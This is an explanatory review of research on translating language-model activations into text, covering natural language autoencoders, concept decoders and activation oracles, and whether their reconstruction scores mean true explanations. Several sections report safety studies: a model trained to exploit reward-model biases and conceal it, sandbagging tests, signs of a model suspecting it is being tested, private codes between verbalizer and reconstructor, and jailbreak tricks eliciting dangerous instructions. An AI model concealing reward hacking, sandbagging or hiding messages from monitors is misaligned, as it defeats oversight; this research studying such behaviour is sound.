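In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) studied a learner that can request a case to distinguish between two explanations, which a search limited to fixed examples doesn't allow. The title refers to an apocryphal story in which Captain Cook's crew asked for an animal's name and wrote down the reply without knowing what question the speaker had answered.

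They created a world of 32 scenes, each with one to four triangles or circles that are red or blue and fast or still. They wrote two small lexicons that divide this world differently.

| Distinction | First lexicon | Second lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | KEPO (triangle), KIMU (circle) | no words |
| Colour and motion | KARI (red), KOLA (blue), KESU (fast), KANO (still) | ZUMU (red and fast), ZAKA (red and still), ZIBO (blue and fast), ZEFU (blue and still) |
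| Number | no words | TAK (even), TIN (odd) |

A language model received one of the lexicons in its system prompt and used it to describe scenes. The learner, an ordinary computer program, had to work out what the six words of the second lexicon meant. It began with 32 candidate meanings for each word, of which eight were single properties and 24 were pairs such as "red and fast". After each scene, it removed every candidate that was inconsistent with whether the model had used the word.

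If the informant says "ZUMU" for a fast red triangle, the word could mean either "red and fast" or "red and triangle". Both meanings give the same answer on 24 of the 32 scenes, so random scenes may take a while to separate them. The learner looks for a scene that splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, such as a fast red circle. It records a prediction before each test scene and accepts a meaning only if every prediction in the round is correct. Words that fail get a second round.

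Over 50 runs with random test scenes and no second round, the learner found an average of 4.18 of the six meanings and got 0.24 wrong. With chosen scenes and a second round, it found 4.72, got none wrong and left 1.28 undecided. A second round with random scenes helped much less and led the learner to make a new mistake, accepting "red and triangle" for ZUMU.

Cordella and Cappelli then tried to mislead the learners by initially showing only scenes on which a false meaning matched the true one. Two learners that could not choose scenes accepted the false meaning every time. The full method eliminated it in all 100 runs in which it could ask about a scene that separated the two. When they removed those scenes from the world, it either left the word undecided or reported both meanings. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to guess when the evidence fits two meanings. It made no errors in this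 experiment, but that follows from the scoring rule. They counted a reported set as wrong only if it lacked the true meaning, which a faithful informant's answers can never eliminate.

Two harder words had meanings outside the 32 candidates. NUR applies when a scene has more objects than the previous one, and GUMO applies when a scene has an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. The program left both undecided in every run. Cordella and Cappelli then had a language model propose new rules, which the program tested before accepting. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 18% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 72%, and the program accepted no wrong meanings. But Sonnet's success on NUR went from 30% to 0% and then to about 90% as the researchers revised the prompt and the code that read its replies. So the number of concepts a search recovers can depend heavily on details unrelated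 to the concepts.

This is a cleaner test than studies of activations, where the correct meanings aren't known. Cordella and Cappelli wrote the lexicon, so they can check every proposed meaning exactly and tell a wrong answer from a case in which the evidence allows several answers.

However, the experiment used meanings given in the prompt rather than meanings found in activations, and the informant only had to apply written rules. In most runs a simple program acted as the informant, and the ten comparable runs with GPT-4o-mini gave identical results. When the simulated informant made mistakes on 2% of word uses, the learner still accepted no wrong meanings, but at 5% it accepted four wrong meanings in 50 runs.

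The method needs only judgments about whether a word applies, so it might work for invented words stored in an embedding. The models in Africa and Holmes's study were good at such judgments, but their weakest results were in the range where Cordella and Cappelli's learner began to make mistakes. A real concept may also have far more than 32 possible meanings.

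## Translating activations into text and back

Cordella and Cappelli's learner only had to work out when a word applied to a scene. An activation holds information about many things at once, such as a text's topic, its grammar and what might come next, and nobody has a complete list of what a given activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need such a list, because it scores a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information about the original, even if its sentences are false.

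Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs at Anthropic and published them in May 2026, credit that proposal and Chalnev, who independently built a very similar system. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report, Chalnev found that the system's descriptions were often plausible but "very lossy", and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

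### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both halves of an NLA begin as copies of the target model, whose activations the NLA is meant to explain. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding. The verbalizer therefore processes the activation as if it were a single unfamiliar word, much as Gemma processed the invented words, and writes four or five short passages about it.

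The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the passages inside another fixed prompt, which presents them as a text to be summarised. A learned linear map (plus a constant) then turns the reconstructor's activation at the end of that prompt into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor never receives the original text, so everything specific to the original activation has to come from the explanation.

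Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and the guess $\hat h$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

The average covers many activations and the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with that of a system that always guesses the average activation $\bar h$:

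$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

For example, suppose the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean. Always guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5 and an FVE of 0. A loss of 0.15 gives an FVE of 0.7, and perfect recovery gives an FVE of 1.

An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error fell by 70%, not that 70% of the claims in the explanations are true or that they name 70% of the concepts in the activation. Properties that account for more of the variation affect the score more, whether or not people care about them. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* points out that repeating the last token of the text helps reconstruction a lot but gives a researcher no new information, while a model's suspicion that it is being tested might account for very little of the variation.

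### The warm start

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began training with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given a later-layer activation in place of a word. They therefore trained both halves on summaries first. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the target model's activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

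For each summary, Claude is instructed to describe the four or five features of a passage that would be most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, in 150 to 200 words at most. One passage, about a political purge in Korea in 1519, breaks off partway through the phrase "Annals of the Joseon". Claude's summary mentions the formal historical style and the coming account of a cabinet meeting, and ends by noting that the word "Joseon" needs to be completed.

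Claude saw the text but not the activation, so each summary is one language model's guess at what another might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the explanations. The search therefore starts from concepts that Claude chose and phrased for human readers. If an NLA later describes activations in recognisable concepts, this starting point may be part of the reason.

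### The reinforcement learning step

After the warm start, the verbalizer has to find explanations that give better reconstructions. Ordinary gradient descent can't pass through the choice of words from one model to the other, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. For the open models they released, each training step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation.
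2. The reconstructor makes a guess from each explanation, and the explanation earns a higher reward the closer the guess is to the activation.
3. An update to the verbalizer makes the explanations with above-average rewards more probable.
4. An update to the reconstructor moves its guesses closer to the true activations.

In practice the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer $V$ from moving far from its warm-start version $V_0$. For an activation $h$, the verbalizer's objective is to maximise

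$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[-\log \lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V(\cdot \mid h)\,\Vert\, V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

where $z$ is an explanation, $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the two versions distribute probability over possible texts.

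FVE grew roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models tested. On Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of training on 16 high-end processors raised it from 0.38 to 0.71.

### What keeps the text short, and what keeps it readable

Explanations must stay under 500 tokens, and this cap is the only part of the method that directly limits their length. Training uses activations from texts longer than the cap, so the verbalizer cannot copy out the whole input. Below the cap, the method does not penalize extra words, just as there is no penalty when researchers merely prompt for a short description.

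The explanations are therefore longer than they need to be. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small per-token penalty during training made the explanations of an NLA for Qwen3-8B 28% shorter, with almost no change in FVE. A tighter cap also removes useless text. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which capped explanations at 150 tokens, a fixed addendum about Carthage disappeared from every explanation within 100 training steps.

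The warm start and the KL penalty keep the text readable. The penalty doesn't reward brevity, although it resembles a description length in that it compares log-probabilities of texts. The warm-start verbalizer also receives the activation, so a long summary that it would probably have written incurs little penalty, while a short but unusual phrase may incur a large one. The penalty preserves the style of Claude's summaries, including their short paragraphs with bold headings.

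Reconstruction alone does not require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE went up. Even with both the warm start and the KL penalty, writing quality declined steadily during training. Neither safeguard checks whether the explanations are true, since the KL penalty only discourages text that the warm-start model would have been unlikely to write.

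### Whether training makes the explanations more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they could say in advance what information an activation should contain. The settings include a classification task, hints in a model's written reasoning, and "safety sandbagging" (sandbagging is deliberate underperformance). A grader read the explanations and tried to recover the information.

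Performance improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on classification. The early explanations therefore already contained most of what this test measures, and the large improvement in reconstruction added little. The researchers also note that a language model with the full text would probably score high on all five tests, so the scores are useful for comparing stages of training but not for showing that anyone needs an NLA to get this information.

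FVE is a poor guide to which of two models has the better explanations. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the target models may partly explain this.

### Tests for hidden codes

The reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes, so the two could develop a private code. For example, a particular word order could come to represent a property of the activation unrelated to what the sentences appear to say. To check for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training.

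These results are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, word order or English spelling, but a code based on meaning would survive all three changes. For example, if the verbalizer mentioned a recipe to encode some unrelated property, a French paraphrase would still mention a recipe.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, which loses information. The other removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent. The researchers don't regard the drop from this second rewrite as clear evidence of a code, because the rewrite removes content. But it does suggest that contradictory claims can help reconstruction, perhaps because two incompatible guesses together convey that the target model was undecided. The search methods that reward consistency would discard one guess, whereas training an NLA for reconstruction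 may favor keeping both.

### Editing an explanation

A stronger test is to change an explanation and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the results:

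$$\Delta = \hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added a multiple of $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer in which earlier research had located the planning.

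The original explanation also contains errors. It gives "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, where the text has "grab it", and it quotes a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. "Rabbit" is still a correct prediction of the rhyme. The researchers interpreted it as a plan, with support from earlier work on how Claude writes couplets. A reader without that background might have dismissed it as another mistake.

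Adding a vector built from text about mice might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the vectors built from the two versions. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

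Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, that the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. On both readings, the reconstructor can turn English into vectors that affect the model roughly as intended. The weaker reading leaves open whether the verbalizer's original English accurately described the activation.

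### True themes and false details

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, because the researchers have the text. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation and judge them. Haiku did this reliably but not perfectly. Many specific claims were false, but most of the false ones were still related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named the source "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not mention.

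Broad claims, such as that the text is about the records of the Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about named people or exact quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, probably because the verbalizer generates each explanation separately and an invented detail tends to change from one to the next. But an error that the verbalizer consistently makes on a certain kind of text would recur too.

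The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error to see why training tolerates false claims. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The wrong title in the Korean example still points to Korean history, which may be enough for reconstruction. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

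The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as FVE rose during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more. The explanations therefore became better at identifying activations without becoming more accurate about the text. The analysis covers only claims about the text, so it gives no error rate for claims about what the model intends or suspects, which are the ones people most want to check.

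### Auditing what a model does not say

One such claim is that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of testing and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, although several of these differences were within noise.

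Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing an artificial-looking prompt or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. This is a familiar problem with concepts that apply to the same cases. The three manipulations were not designed to separate "being tested" from "an artificial prompt", which would require cases where only one applies, such as a realistic test or an oddly worded request from a real user.

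In an auditing game, researchers trained a hidden fact into a version of Haiku 3.5, so they knew what an auditor should find. They first trained the model on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented grading errors.

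Anthropic reports that auditing agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, read the NLA's explanations along the response, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". The NLA helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

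This is good evidence that the explanations can contain something true, specific and absent from the conversation. But the information may not have come from the activation, because the verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

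### Passing a list of concepts instead of a text

An NLA passes free text from one model to the other. Two related methods pass something different and train on a different task.

| Method | What the second model receives | What it learns to produce | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | an English text | the original activation | under 500 tokens |
| Predictive concept decoder | a list of learned concepts | upcoming text, then answers to questions | 16 concepts per token |
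| Activation oracle | the activation itself and a question | an answer | none |

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe the method in the second row, which they developed at the research organisation Transluce. An encoder holds a dictionary of 32,768 directions. For each token it measures how strongly the activation $a$ points along every direction, keeps the 16 largest values, and turns them back into a vector:

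$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\right)$$

TopK keeps the 16 largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{emb}}$ and $b$ are learned. Specifying which 16 of the 32,768 concepts are active takes about 196 bits per token. This figure excludes the concepts' strengths, which also pass through.

A decoder, another copy of the target model with some extra trainable weights, reads the result. In the first stage of training, the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes 32 tokens of web text. The decoder receives the encoded activations from the last 16 tokens and must predict the next 16. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user. The encoder does not receive the question, so it must select concepts useful for many questions.

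Almost a third of the concepts became inactive during a training run on 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues then added a term that pushes unused directions towards current activations, which kept more than 90% of the concepts in use. Automatic ratings of how well short descriptions fit the concepts then improved with more data, but levelled off at around 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders with 50 active entries eventually did better.

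The second stage left out questions about users' gender and age. On these questions, the decoder still matched one that read the full activations, as long as the first stage used at least 36 million tokens. But the concepts behind a correct answer may not be the ones a person would name. In one example where the right answer was "male", the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder can infer gender from men's names, so it could learn to answer correctly without a separate concept for "male".

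A separate system writes the concept descriptions afterwards, from text that activates each direction, so they are not what passes between the models. Like any feature description, they can be too broad or too narrow. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the match is weak evidence for the decoder's explanation.

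A similar case has better evidence. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what else the model was representing, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is evidence that the model uses date concepts when it makes the mistake.

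A list of 16 concepts can leave out important information that the activations contain. Huang and colleagues used several tricks to make Llama give dangerous instructions, then asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. When the trick presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. With a more complicated trick, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

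### Asking questions of an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read activations alongside an ordinary question and answer it. These oracles answer directly, without an intermediate written explanation or list of concepts. The training set had about a million examples with known correct answers, of three kinds: questions about the instructions another model had received, yes-or-no classification questions, and requests for the words just before or after the activation.

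In the hardest tests, the oracle had to answer questions about things that appeared nowhere in the text. Some target models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had memorised facts about fictional people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Its accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food was about 14% for the open models, up from about 5% without training, and 35% for Haiku 3.5.

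These results show that an oracle can sometimes recover what a model has learned, but most of its answers on these tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to oracles reconstructing nearby text and paraphrasing it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce this problem with different training data.

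The wording of a question can also supply the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers further to act as oracles, and found that simply rewording the questions shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. A question also names a concept, so a "yes" may show only that the concept was a plausible guess.

A verbalizer gets no such cue. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle about Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

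## Whether a good reconstruction score means a true explanation

The explanations that mentioned Russian led researchers to faulty training data, which they could check the explanations against. Most explanations come with only a reconstruction score. Since May 2026, several researchers have tested, mostly on small open models, how well that score predicts whether an explanation is true.

### Starting from false summaries

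In a subtler version of the experiment that added a sentence about Carthage to every warm-start summary, Claude was told to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a feature of the text to the city's merchant networks. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of this too, probably because the comparisons used up tokens without helping the reconstructor. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage.

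False statements were much harder to remove. The researchers told Claude to find the two or three features of a text that would best predict its next words, and then to write related nonsense instead of stating them. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. It still nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

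They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from these summaries and another from normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in both NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts.

| Warm-start summaries | FVE from Claude's summaries | FVE after reinforcement learning | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

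This result fails the basic test for artefacts of the search. Changing the starting point made true claims roughly ten times rarer but lowered the final score by only 0.02. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's explanations less truthful while improving its reconstructions.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named things and 24% about details were judged true. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the NLA with less truthful explanations. The judge also compared claims with the text, not with the activation. If an activation represented the text incorrectly, a true description of that activation would be judged false, though this can hardly explain an error rate above 90%.

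The researchers suggest two ways in which mostly false text could reconstruct an activation so well. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token, and earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the others had little effect. An NLA that started from only the last paragraphs of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. For example, a false history of a textile craft still shows that the text is about textiles.

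In a discussion of these results, an experimenter tried a warm start without descriptions, training the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the real tokens, but the verbalizer recovered them poorly, and the two together reached only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the normal NLA in the main experiment. The experimenter called this a quick test and had little confidence in the result.

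The explanations from this version read like passages from similar documents. For a text about a web development company warning a television network that another developer was cheating it, the verbalizer produced a testimonial about the stress of finding a new web developer among "multiple unreliable vendors". For a passage of Aristophanes on what people learn from their enemies, it produced an old-fashioned paragraph about friendship that ended by repeating the passage's last phrase several times. If the result holds up, an NLA can convey about as much of an activation by imitating the text as by describing it. The warm start would then determine which it does, since the two score about the same.

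### Looking for hidden reasoning

Auditors mainly want to know what a model has worked out without writing it down. To test whether explanations show this, researchers gave three open models about 900 easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded the NLA's explanation at the last token before the answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each got 45 right. The table shows how often the explanations had each property.

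| Property of the explanation | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Shows something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

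One of the best explanations came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Most explanations were far less clear, with several candidate answers and fragments of unrelated problems. The explanations for Qwen2.5-7B were much worse than those for Gemma and Llama.

Even in the good cases, the verbalizer may have made up the steps. It is a language model that knows some mathematics, so if it can guess the problem and the answer from the activation, it could make up suitable steps. This would fit the table, because steps that lead to a right answer are easier to make up than steps that lead to a wrong one.

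A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statements, without access to any activation. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real explanation, but the best of ten did as well. The researchers also varied the price of a can of soup in one problem. For all three models, always guessing the average activation across the variants came closer to the actual activations than the reconstructions did. The NLA for Gemma still picked up some of the difference between prices, but its errors were larger than the differences it needed to capture.

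Wrong answers are a stricter test because a true explanation should sometimes reveal the mistake. One problem asked for the smallest *n* for which both $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers replaced the mistaken idea in the explanation and steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions, it answered 6.

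That edit is the same kind that turned "rabbit" into "mouse", but a control experiment weakens it as causal evidence. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for such edits, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from another problem corrected 10. Nearly any edit of the right size may be enough to change an uncertain answer, so an edit supports an explanation only if unrelated edits do not have the same effect. Claude Opus 4.7 could also guess the Carmichael mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

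The low scores may not be due only to flaws in the NLAs. These models may do little reasoning of this kind before they answer, in which case even a perfect explanation would contain little of it.

### Predicting digits without describing the method

A study of multiplication found much more regular explanations. Qwen2.5-7B writes the product of two numbers one digit at a time, so a researcher could get an explanation for each digit. When asked for 7 × 24, Qwen correctly wrote 168. The explanation for the "1" included 9 × 12 = 108, the one for the "6" included 2 × 8 = 16, and the one for the "8" included 12 × 14 = 168.

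In 90.5% of cases, the explanation named a substitute problem whose stated result had the right digit in the right place, compared with 15% when the researcher paired explanations with digits at random. The explanations seem to describe a method in which Qwen finds each digit by retrieving an easier product that shares it.

However, the stated results were rarely the correct answers to the substitute problems, which would be odd if Qwen were recalling those products. The researcher also changed the digit in an explanation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and put it into Qwen, but Qwen wrote the new digit only about 5% of the time. Stronger steering usually broke the model before it had the intended effect.

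The explanations carry information about Qwen's output, including its mistakes. In 137 cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the explanation hinted at the same wrong digit 64% of the time and at the correct one only once. A verbalizer that did the multiplication correctly itself would have hinted at the correct digit instead. But the verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen, so it could have made the same mistakes independently.

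Follow-up experiments suggest that the verbalizer may finish the calculation itself. A linear probe trained on layer 20, the layer the NLA reads, predicted the digit with 50.8% accuracy, though the right digit was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. When another researcher copied activations from one multiplication prompt into another, the first prompt's answer rarely appeared if the activations were copied at layer 20, but reliably appeared if they were copied at layer 24. Qwen therefore seems to have narrowed down the digit by layer 20 without settling on it.

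Someone who read these explanations could predict Qwen's next digit very well and still be wrong about how Qwen multiplies. So an explanation can recover a concept in the predictive sense without naming anything the model uses.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this gap follows from how an NLA is trained. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to distinguish it from others. An explanation can supply that information and still be wrong about what the activation does.

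Their main example is an explanation with two parts. One part links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", which identifies it. The other part is that the model has chosen to deliver bad news gently, which describes the activation's role. Replacing this second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new words change the reconstruction. If the reconstruction stays the same, the false explanation scores as well as the true one.

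In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The experiment tested the claim that the model was using Texas through a prediction about its behaviour that could have failed, whereas a reconstruction score involves no such prediction.

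The main evidence on the other side comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This suggests that truth and the score are at least weakly related. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text tend to be closest to its activation, so a reconstructor that responds only to closeness would produce the same result. Closeness would also explain why false but related claims helped more than unrelated ones. They add that the experiment didn't test any description of what an activation does.

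Another experiment better separates whether an explanation is true from how well it reconstructs the activation. A researcher trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B and found that about 90% of the specific details in its explanations, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the text. The researcher then replaced these details with others of the same kind, such as one city with another. Because most of the details were already false, this barely changed how much of the explanation was true, but FVE fell by 0.219. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the details lowered FVE by only 0.072. Evidently, a wrong name can help identify an activation in a way that a different wrong name doesn't.

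By this argument, a high score doesn't guarantee a true description. How often descriptions are false depends on the model and on training, so we can't infer it from the argument alone. Šekrst and Geld overstate the point when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to the descriptive part, since they accept elsewhere that descriptive words can move the reconstruction. But a false description still scores as high as a true one if it moves the reconstruction equally well.

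They propose separating the two parts of each explanation and marking the descriptive part as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. One could edit the description and compare the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the description. If it changes, one can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. The competition problems show that this check also needs unrelated edits for comparison.

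They would also report the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. This is a sensible warning, but it assumes that claims about reasoning are wrong at least as often as claims about the text, which nobody has measured.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how many of an explanation's claims the reconstruction depends on. The audit used 1,517 specific claims from explanations written by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative, left the rest of the text alone, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases.

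The true share is probably higher, because in a control, a related test detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activation. The audit seems to conflict with the experiment in which replacing details lowered the score by 0.219, possibly because that experiment replaced all the details at once. An explanation may repeat the same information in several places, so changing only one claim could leave enough of it intact.

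Paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the reconstructions, but masking content words ruined them. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text and that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation. Linear probes support this, since they recovered the gist about three times as well as specific facts. A verbalizer that states any of these missing facts has to guess them.

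Dingeto also built a small artificial setting where a template generated every text and the correct content of each activation was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false words that the reconstruction depended on. To confirm this, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

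The developers' tests with paraphrases and translations would probably have missed codes of this kind. It is unclear how common they are in large NLAs, where the verbalizer can draw on a whole language but is penalized for drifting from its warm start. Training a second reconstructor and exchanging the two would test this with fairly little compute.

### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked their explanations throughout training. Another language model could answer more questions about the text from the later explanations, but these were also less accurate and less well written. FVE correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of false or unsupported claims and writing defects. The developers had found a roughly flat rate of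 false claims for Claude models, so the increase may be specific to smaller models.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single answer. Many activations could lead to the same explanation $z$. If $\mu(z)$ is their average and all activations have length 1, the smallest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

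where $u$ is the reconstructor's guess. Only the average matters, so an explanation can rule out many activations without earning any reward.

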